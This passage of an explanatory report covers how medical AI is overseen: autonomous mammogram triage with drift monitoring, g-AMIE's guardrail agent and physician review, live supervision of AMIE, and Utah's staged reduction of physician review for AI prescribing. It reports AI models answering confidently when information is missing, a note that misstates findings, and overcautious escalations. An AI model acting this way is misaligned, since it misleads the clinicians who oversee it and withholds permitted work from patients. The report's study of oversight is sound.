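The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, so sensitivity with AI is about 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, which would raise sensitivity even if the extra cancers were harmless. However, sensitivity improved for invasive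 cancer and not for cancer in situ, so overdiagnosis of in situ cancer is unlikely to explain the gain.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, points out other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Even so, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

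### Clearing exams without a radiologist

On September 2, 2026, Vara announced a European safety certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. According to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), an investor's copy of the press release, the certificate allows the software to report clearly normal exams in organized screening programs without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. This goes further than the PRAIM simulation, in which both radiologists still read the other exams.

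Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. According to the company, ATMON sets each screening center's operating point and tracks changes in mammography machines, software health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, the center goes back to having radiologists read every exam. The announcement doesn't give the limits.

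Independent evidence suggests that screening programs need something like this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the data differed so much from their earlier test data. A threshold tested on one version of the software may also not suit the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one.

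Monitoring of this kind should catch a change in the share of exams tagged normal much faster than a rise in missed cancers. The median center in PRAIM screened roughly 2,000 women a month. At that volume, the share tagged normal would vary by only about one percentage point from month to month by chance, so a five-point shift caused by a new machine would soon stand out. But such a center finds only about 12 cancers a month. If the AI began to miss a tenth of them, the center would find about one fewer a month, which is well within normal variation.

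Having radiologists audit a random sample of the cleared exams, as Nash and colleagues suggest for chest X-rays, would be slow too. At the rate in PRAIM, they would have to read about 5,800 exams tagged normal to find one cancer. Interval cancers would reveal more of the missed cancers, but only after months or years.

The clinical evidence for the certified use is also indirect. Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of its evidence base, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading. PRAIM's only results about leaving exams unread come from the simulation. The Next Web also notes that Vara has not named the body that assessed the product, and MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded PRAIM.

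A Spanish trial came closer to testing autonomous triage, although with Transpara instead of Vara's software. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues used the mammograms of 31,301 women to compare standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI cleared low-risk exams and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

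According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the researchers applied both strategies to every woman, so no one depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safer and allowed a direct comparison on the same exams. The extra cancers must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, since leaving exams unread can't add detections. Detection improved only for ordinary mammograms and stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

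Screening programs across Europe can now use autonomous triage if their national guidelines allow it. Vara reports that more than half of Germany's screening program runs on its software, but that figure covers all uses of the software. Neither its announcement nor the press coverage names a program that has switched to autonomous triage, and Vara does not expect programs to adopt it "tomorrow".

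## Conversational AI that leaves advice to a physician

A deferral rule for mammograms decides who reads an image that is already complete, whereas a chatbot that interviews patients builds the case as it asks questions. The patient can also ask questions, such as whether the pain could be cancer. Because the patient sees each answer immediately, a check at the end of the conversation would come too late. The system therefore has to decide, for each reply, what it may say and what to leave to a physician.

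*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's research chatbot for diagnosis. g-AMIE defers to a physician based on the topic, regardless of the model's confidence. It takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individualized medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient. This is called asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation. It is a form of sign-off in which coverage, the share of cases the AI decides alone, is zero.

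### How g-AMIE works

Individualized medical advice here means either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change.

A consultation has five steps:

1. **Intake.** The system asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and medical history, and updates a private summary before each reply. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
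2. **Testing the diagnoses.** It asks questions that would help tell the candidates apart, and revises the list after each answer. It stops when its confidence is high or it reaches another limit.
3. **Conclusion.** It summarizes what it has heard, asks the patient to correct or add to it, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. **Drafting.** It writes a note in four parts (what the patient reported, any measurements, the assessment and the plan), then a draft message to the patient.
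5. **Review.** The physician sees the transcript, note and message on one screen, and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The third step can reveal important symptoms that the system did not ask about. In one simulated case, a woman with burning stomach pain read the summary and added that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding.

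Worried patients push for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. To test this agent, three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations for advice. All three agreed on only 80% of the turns, so even people disagree about what counts as advice. The agent matched the final labels 96% of the time. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used only the labels of the two students who agreed most, and developed the agent's instructions on the same conversations. Even at 96%, with 13 turns per conversation, the agent would make about one mistake every two conversations, though some would be harmless false alarms.

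### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. Actors played each one three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (US clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The human clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of physicians rated the results.

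| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

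The first two rows don't add up to 100% because raters were unsure about some conversations. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A single rater judged each conversation, which is a weakness given how often the students disagreed.

A Gemini model, from the same family as the one g-AMIE uses, scored the top diagnoses against the scenario's answer. Physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher, so the ranking does not depend on the AI judge. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups.

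Vedadi and colleagues warn that the trial probably underestimates clinicians. Physicians learn to form and test diagnoses while they interview patients, and they normally share their thinking as they go. In the trial, they had to type, hold back their conclusions and follow an unfamiliar procedure without training. Although the trial is good evidence that an AI can do a job designed for an AI, it does little to show that the AI is better than a nurse practitioner at ordinary care.

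### What the reviewing physicians changed

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed across all three groups, most often in the plan. But their edits to g-AMIE's cases improved the diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, in 10 to 12 scenarios. Some of this difference is to be expected, since a better draft leaves less room for improvement.

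Some mistakes also remained after review. Independent raters judged that reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. The approved plan for the woman with stomach pain, who probably had a peptic ulcer, did not specify a test for *H. pylori*, the bacterium that causes many ulcers, although the plans from both human groups did. Raters also found that g-AMIE and the human groups often failed to recommend more urgent care when a scenario required it, but reviewers commonly added such recommendations.

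Reviewers seem to have been better at catching invented facts than omissions. Notes written by humans and by g-AMIE contained false details at similar rates, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected these details. One g-AMIE note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against gallbladder inflammation. A reviewer can find that error by reading the transcript, but the transcript won't help if nobody asked the right question.

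Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, however, and typing slows a consultation down, so the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller. Physicians also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's long notes than the human-written ones, and they described the editing as mentally demanding.

### AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel

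The first test with real patients used a different arrangement, in which 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). The paper came out in March 2026, and *The Lancet* has since published the study, according to Schaekermann (2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

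This version of AMIE did not withhold diagnoses. At the end of the chat it told patients what they might have, framed as possibilities to discuss with their clinician, and suggested next steps if they asked. The safeguard was a physician who watched every chat live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
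- significant distress caused by the AI
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

No supervisor stopped a chat on these grounds, but in three chats the supervisor added something. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

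AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. It was in the top three for 75% of them and first for 56%. The final diagnoses came from a review of medical records eight weeks later. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested largely on the judgment of clinicians who had been sent AMIE's list before the visit. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those cases, perhaps partly because its list had influenced the diagnosis.

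Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally, and found no significant difference in the safety of their treatment plans. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patients and reading their medical records and AMIE's transcript. Neither the patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so the plans did not affect care.

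The clinicians mostly liked the system. They completed 60 surveys, but in 16 they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output. In the other 44, they rated it helpful in 75% and somewhat harmful in one, and in 57% they thought it had changed what they did. In interviews, they said they could spend more of the visit checking information and less collecting it. Some found it inefficient to prepare for the same patient twice. Supervisors worried that clinicians might fix on AMIE's suggestions too early.

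### What 100 conversations can rule out

There could still be some risk even though none of the 100 chats needed a stop. If a fraction *p* of conversations needed one, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 37%, so the result would be unsurprising. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, the upper 95% bound. The study therefore makes a rate above 3% unlikely but can't distinguish 2% from zero.

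A 3% rate of stopped conversations would be high for a busy clinic. This clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so that rate would mean about 44 stopped conversations. Lowering the upper bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive conversations without a stop. The researchers switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 patients, so the bound for either model alone is about 6%.

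The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer and knew that a physician was watching. No participant was sent to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognizes an emergency, which consumer chatbots have failed to do. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, call this responsible design for a feasibility study but "the exact inverse of autonomous triage".

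A single-arm study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made visits safer, faster or more accurate. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge this in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. Before the Beth Israel results came out, Google announced a nationwide randomized study with the healthcare provider Included Health (Google Research, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*).

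### Reviewing afterwards or watching live

Live supervision is labor-intensive. At Beth Israel, a physician had to watch the whole chat, and the patient then saw another clinician anyway. Someone also had to schedule the chat and help patients share their screens. If a physician reviews the cases afterwards instead, the AI can interview patients at any hour, but patients have to wait for an answer.

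The two arrangements also catch different errors. A live supervisor can respond immediately to chest pain or distress, correct a false statement before the patient acts on it, and ask a question the AI forgot. The Beth Israel supervisor checked for an emergency while the patient was still there, but under asynchronous oversight that check would have waited until a physician opened the case. g-AMIE's reviewers could request another consultation, but several wanted more direct options, such as calling the patient or an ambulance.

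Review after the conversation is better suited than live supervision to catching errors in the diagnosis and plan, because the physician can study the whole case before the patient receives any advice. But it can't undo what the AI has already said, so it depends more heavily on the guardrail agent.

Some services fall in between. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Utah's prescribing pilots instead remove physician approval in stages.

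### Whether models ask for help when information is missing

Unlike a chatbot that advises some patients and refers the rest, g-AMIE doesn't have to recognize which cases are too hard for it, because it withholds advice from everyone. But it still uses its own confidence to decide when to stop asking questions. In the Beth Israel data, Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on whether or not its diagnoses were right, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide for that decision.

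*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four general-purpose models by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A careful model would point out the gap, ask a question or qualify its answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer anyway in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, in 33%.

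Models from other companies did the scoring for those figures. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies, its failure rate was only 14%. On a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges accepted 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The true failure rates may therefore be higher. They could also be lower, because the deletions were crude and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely.

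Models seem especially unlikely to ask for help. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice medical questions with an option to decline. On difficult real cases, GPT-5.2 declined about half the time when the option was "none of the above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong diagnosis. Wording may explain part of the drop, since a model that detects that the right diagnosis is missing could reasonably reject "I don't know" as untrue, but that doesn't justify choosing a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.2 was the newest of the 17 models tested, and others have since replaced it.

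Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations that comes closer to what a triage chatbot would face. When the researchers cut the history to 20% of its content, the share of cases that models identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

Telling a model to ask more questions does not reliably improve its diagnoses. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one experiment in which it lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. Structured questioning looks more promising. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a randomized study of 13,917 people in which chatbots that conducted a systematic symptom interview before naming a diagnosis did better than ones that let the user lead the conversation.

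Another approach uses ordinary code, rather than the language model, to decide when to ask the clinician for missing information. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) proposes this for clinical risk scores. The model only reads the patient's notes and marks each fact as present, absent or unknown. The code then works out the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. Suppose a score of 5 means high risk, and a patient has 3 points with one unknown worth 1 point. The score can't reach 5, so the system doesn't need to ask. If the unknown were worth 2 points, it would ask the clinician. This works only where a fixed formula exists, and there isn't one for most of the problems patients bring to a chatbot.

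## AI prescribing in Utah and the gradual removal of physician review

g-AMIE's design requires a physician to approve every message, however well the system has performed. Utah is instead trying to have physicians check every decision at first and fewer as evidence builds up. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service from the company Doctronic, for $4 according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Normally, only licensed professionals may renew prescriptions. Under its "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets officials waive some rules while a company tests a technology, Utah agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

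The pilot addresses a real problem. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) points out that many patients can't easily get to a doctor or afford the visit, that doctors aren't paid for renewing prescriptions by email, and that many long-term prescriptions change little.

### From request to pharmacy

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A request goes through five steps:

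1. **Identity.** The patient creates an account and proves who they are through an outside verification company.
2. **Prescription.** The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, matches the name, and checks Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, for a more recent prescription.
3. **Questions.** The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
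4. **Decision.** The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician.
5. **Pharmacy.** The renewal arrives with a label identifying it as AI-generated. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the patient may be having complications from the drug, or if the case is outside the guidelines or too complex. The contract mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't specify them. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. But if the software can't confirm the patient's name or read the label, it offers only an email address for technical support.

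### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In the terms used earlier, phase one is sign-off and phase two is an audit of every case. Phase three is deferral with a partial audit, because the AI decides the cases it considers routine and physicians see only the cases it escalates and a sample of the rest.

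Accounts of the pilot disagree about these numbers. Nonalgorithmic describes phase one as the first 250 requests *in each group of medicines*, which would be a much stricter test. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 requests before every class reached phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than the contract's review of every renewal.

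The contract also doesn't set a score that the AI must reach on the measures listed for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with it. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can start, and without a set score, they decide what counts as consistent.

### Results so far

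Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, which work out as follows for 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Renewal appropriate (91%) | 655 |
| Renew (72%) | More information needed, such as lab results (9%) | 65 |
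| Escalate (28%) | Escalation appropriate (69%) | 193 |
| Escalate (28%) | Escalation overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

If the physicians were right, 258 of these requests needed a closer look, and the AI escalated 193 of them (75%) but not the other 65. The 87 overly cautious escalations took some of the physicians' time but put nobody at risk. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would raise coverage but could also let through more requests that need a closer look. The state's AI office welcomed the extra caution and saw no urgent need to reduce it.

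Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors, which is higher than the 91% in the table because it includes second reviews. Fierce Healthcare reports that when the first physician wanted more information, a second physician also reviewed the case, and that 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of them found appropriate. Counting this way would move about 43 of the table's 65 doubtful renewals into the "appropriate" row and leave 22.

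This way of counting could only raise the agreement rate. A second opinion could overturn the first physician's objection to a renewal, but nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first physician had accepted. The share that both physicians would have accepted is at most 91%, and probably lower. So 91% is the better measure of how often a doctor agrees with the AI.

Even the 91% is fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about, as g-AMIE's reviewers could.

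Later figures look less impressive. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the service received from January through September. Many requests may have ended before the AI made any recommendation, for example because the drug wasn't on the list, but that is a guess. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both physicians had disagreed with the AI.

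Nobody has publicly reported serious harm to a patient, and Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot seven months after launch, it was still in phase one, in which physicians approve every renewal before it goes out. These results therefore reflect the AI and physicians working together, and provide little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

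In March, Mello criticized the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one, using ten volunteer clinicians.

### The medical board's objections

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without this judgment patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, made a similar point to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) and complained that officials had given the board no say. Mello adds that doctors use expiring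 prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. Their main argument was that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. This is a reasonable response to the demand for an immediate halt, but it doesn't address the board's deeper objection to refills without physician review, which the pilot is designed to remove. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

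### The dispute over health records

Critics also object that the AI decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood test results, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Patients may not know these things or think to mention them. According to a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* quoted by Nonalgorithmic, escalation rules can't make up for this because they can't respond to data the system doesn't have.

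In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) set out three options. The strictest would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The loosest would leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended the middle option, under which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or take the appointment, but can still renew the prescription if they refuse and give a reason.

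The office's best argument is that ordinary care often falls short of the strict standard too. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can already give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone, and busy clinics approve many renewals without much individual review. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But the office concedes in its memorandum that emergency refills are an imperfect comparison. A patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

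The office also argues, less convincingly, that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposes requiring recent blood tests for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone or any of several drugs that prevent clots, all of which are on the list. It also notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

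The proposed changes would considerably tighten the pilot's rules for the riskiest drugs. The office wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the pilot. Before renewing a clot-preventing drug, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting medicines, and escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients taking these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. This would be a useful change from the original design because human review would depend on how dangerous a mistake would be, as well as on how many patients the system had already handled.

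### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's system evaluates a patient's acne and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

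Nolla's AI has the harder clinical task because it must decide whether the patient has acne, while Doctronic's AI continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. However, a wrongly prescribed acne cream usually does less damage than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so a shorter period of full review is defensible.

Utah also seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla provides for outside auditors, vetted by the office, to check the results using de-identified patient data. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, which Doctronic had tried to do in its own.

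### What a few hundred reviews can detect

Staged review depends on physicians seeing some of the AI's serious mistakes, if it makes any, before review is reduced. This works well for common mistakes, but too few cases are reviewed to reliably reveal rare ones. If the AI made a serious error in one of every 500 decisions, there would be about an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) that 100 reviewed cases would include none, by the same calculation used for the Beth Israel chats.

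| Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing no error at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 500 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, approval stage) | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 1% | 37% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases one and two) | Under 0.1% | 8% | 29% |

(This counts one decision per patient.)

If one patient in 100 got a seriously wrong prescription, Nolla would therefore still have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing its approval stage without a visible error. Doctronic's first two phases together are a much better test. They would very probably reveal an error rate of 1 in 500, although most of the reviews in these phases happen after the prescription has gone out.

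The table also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, an error rate of 1 in 500 looks to them like 1 in 1,000, and the chance that 100 reviews find no errors rises to 90%.

Sampling in the last phase is an even weaker check. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, two of them with serious errors, and physicians review a random 10%. On average they would find one error every five months, and by then about ten patients would have received a bad renewal. Doctronic's actual volume has been much lower, with fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, or under 67 a month. At that rate, a 10% sample would be six or seven cases a month, and physicians would need well over a year to review 100.

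Hospitals or regulators could get more from the same number of reviews by checking some kinds of cases more often than others. Physicians might check every renewal of a clot-preventing drug, for instance, but very few renewals of vitamin D. The contract also provides for a language model to review every conversation. This gets around the limit on how many cases physicians can review, but the two models may overlook the same things.

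The software may also change after physicians have reviewed it. Mello warns that once an organization has adopted an AI tool, the tool's maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's contract anticipates regular updates, including training on clinical outcomes, and the company has already discussed adjusting the system to approve more requests. After a large enough update, the first 250 reviews would mostly be evidence about the old software. It would then be sensible to return to full review for a while, but the contract does not require this.

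## Learning from clinicians' labels and treatment decisions

Doctronic's contract allows its software to be trained on clinical outcomes. Most chest X-ray models instead learn from radiologists' reports on past X-rays, and some treatment models learn from what doctors prescribed. These models are trained to match clinicians' judgment, so the approach works only as well as that judgment did.

### How readings become labels

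A label is the answer developers attach to a training case, such as a diagnosis, a grade or, for language models, a rating of a reply. For chest X-rays, developers usually run software over radiologists' old reports to extract the findings, which is cheap enough to do for hundreds of thousands of images. They can also pay clinicians to label the images directly.

Labelling an image and labelling its report can give different labels for the same patient. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, point out that a radiologist writing a report knows the clinical context, while an annotator usually sees only the image. They had two consultant radiologists label 650 films and, separately, the reports on those films. The models ranked differently depending on which labels were treated as correct, and for some findings the best model by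 one set of labels failed by the other. A claim that a model matches radiologists therefore depends on whether the radiologists labelled the images or the reports.

Readers also disagree when they see the same image, and developers have three common ways to settle on one label:

- *Majority vote* takes the most frequent answer and treats all readers as equally reliable.
- *Adjudication* has the readers discuss the case until they agree, or lets a senior reader decide.
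- *Reader models* estimate each reader's error rates and weigh the answers accordingly.

The classic reader model is Dawid and Skene's, from 1979. *CrowdAgent* (2025) explains that it keeps a table for each reader, with the probability of each answer given each true condition. Because the true conditions are unknown at the start, the method works in rounds. It can start with the majority vote, use that to estimate each reader's error rates, use those rates to recalculate the probability of disease in each image, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

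### Three readers of unequal accuracy

Suppose three readers label 10,000 eye photographs, of which 2,000 show disease. Reader A flags 90% of the diseased images and 1% of the healthy ones. Readers B and C each flag 60% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. All three make their mistakes independently.

Reader A flags an image, and B and C clear it. The majority vote is "healthy". But this pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the eye is diseased and only 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.009 if it is healthy. Since 20% of the images show disease, the probability of disease is

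(0.2 × 0.144) / (0.2 × 0.144 + 0.8 × 0.009) = 80%

A reader model that had estimated these error rates correctly would label the image as diseased. It would do the same whenever A flagged an image or both B and C did. Over the whole set, the expected results are:

| Source of the label | Diseased images labeled healthy | Healthy images labeled diseased | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader B or C alone | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
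| Majority vote | 416 | 28 | 444 |
| Reader A alone | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Reader model | 128 | 100 | 228 |

Majority vote does worse than A alone because the two weaker readers keep outvoting the best one. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated annotators. The Dawid-Skene model was more accurate than majority vote by six to seven percentage points, and by about nine to eleven points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms.

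Eye specialists make the same kind of error seen with shopping categories. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then in discussion. Measured against the grades they finally agreed on, each specialist had a specificity of about 99% but a sensitivity of only 74.4% to 82.1% for moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote raised sensitivity to 88.1%, so voting helped when the readers were of similar ability. The other 11.9% of cases were found only in discussion.

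Discussion found more because readers' mistakes aren't independent. Dust on a camera lens can look like a tiny lesion in image after image, and several readers may mistake it for one. Adjudication can correct an error that all the readers share, which no vote or reader model can do, but its result is still an opinion. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which covers errors in chatbots' medical answers, notes that researchers usually adjudicate a case once and treat the result as final, even though medical experts sometimes disagree.

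Adjudication is also expensive. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 images, which helped them choose the model's settings. The model performed about as well as individual specialists. Adjudicated grades also made real improvements in the model easier to see. When the researchers scored its detection of mild or worse disease against majority votes, higher image resolution seemed to improve performance by only about 1%. When they scored it against adjudicated grades, higher resolution raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984.

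### Why a model inherits its teacher's mistakes

Training pushes a model to assign a high probability to each case's label. For images that look alike, the model therefore scores best when its predicted probability of disease matches the share that the clinician labeled diseased.

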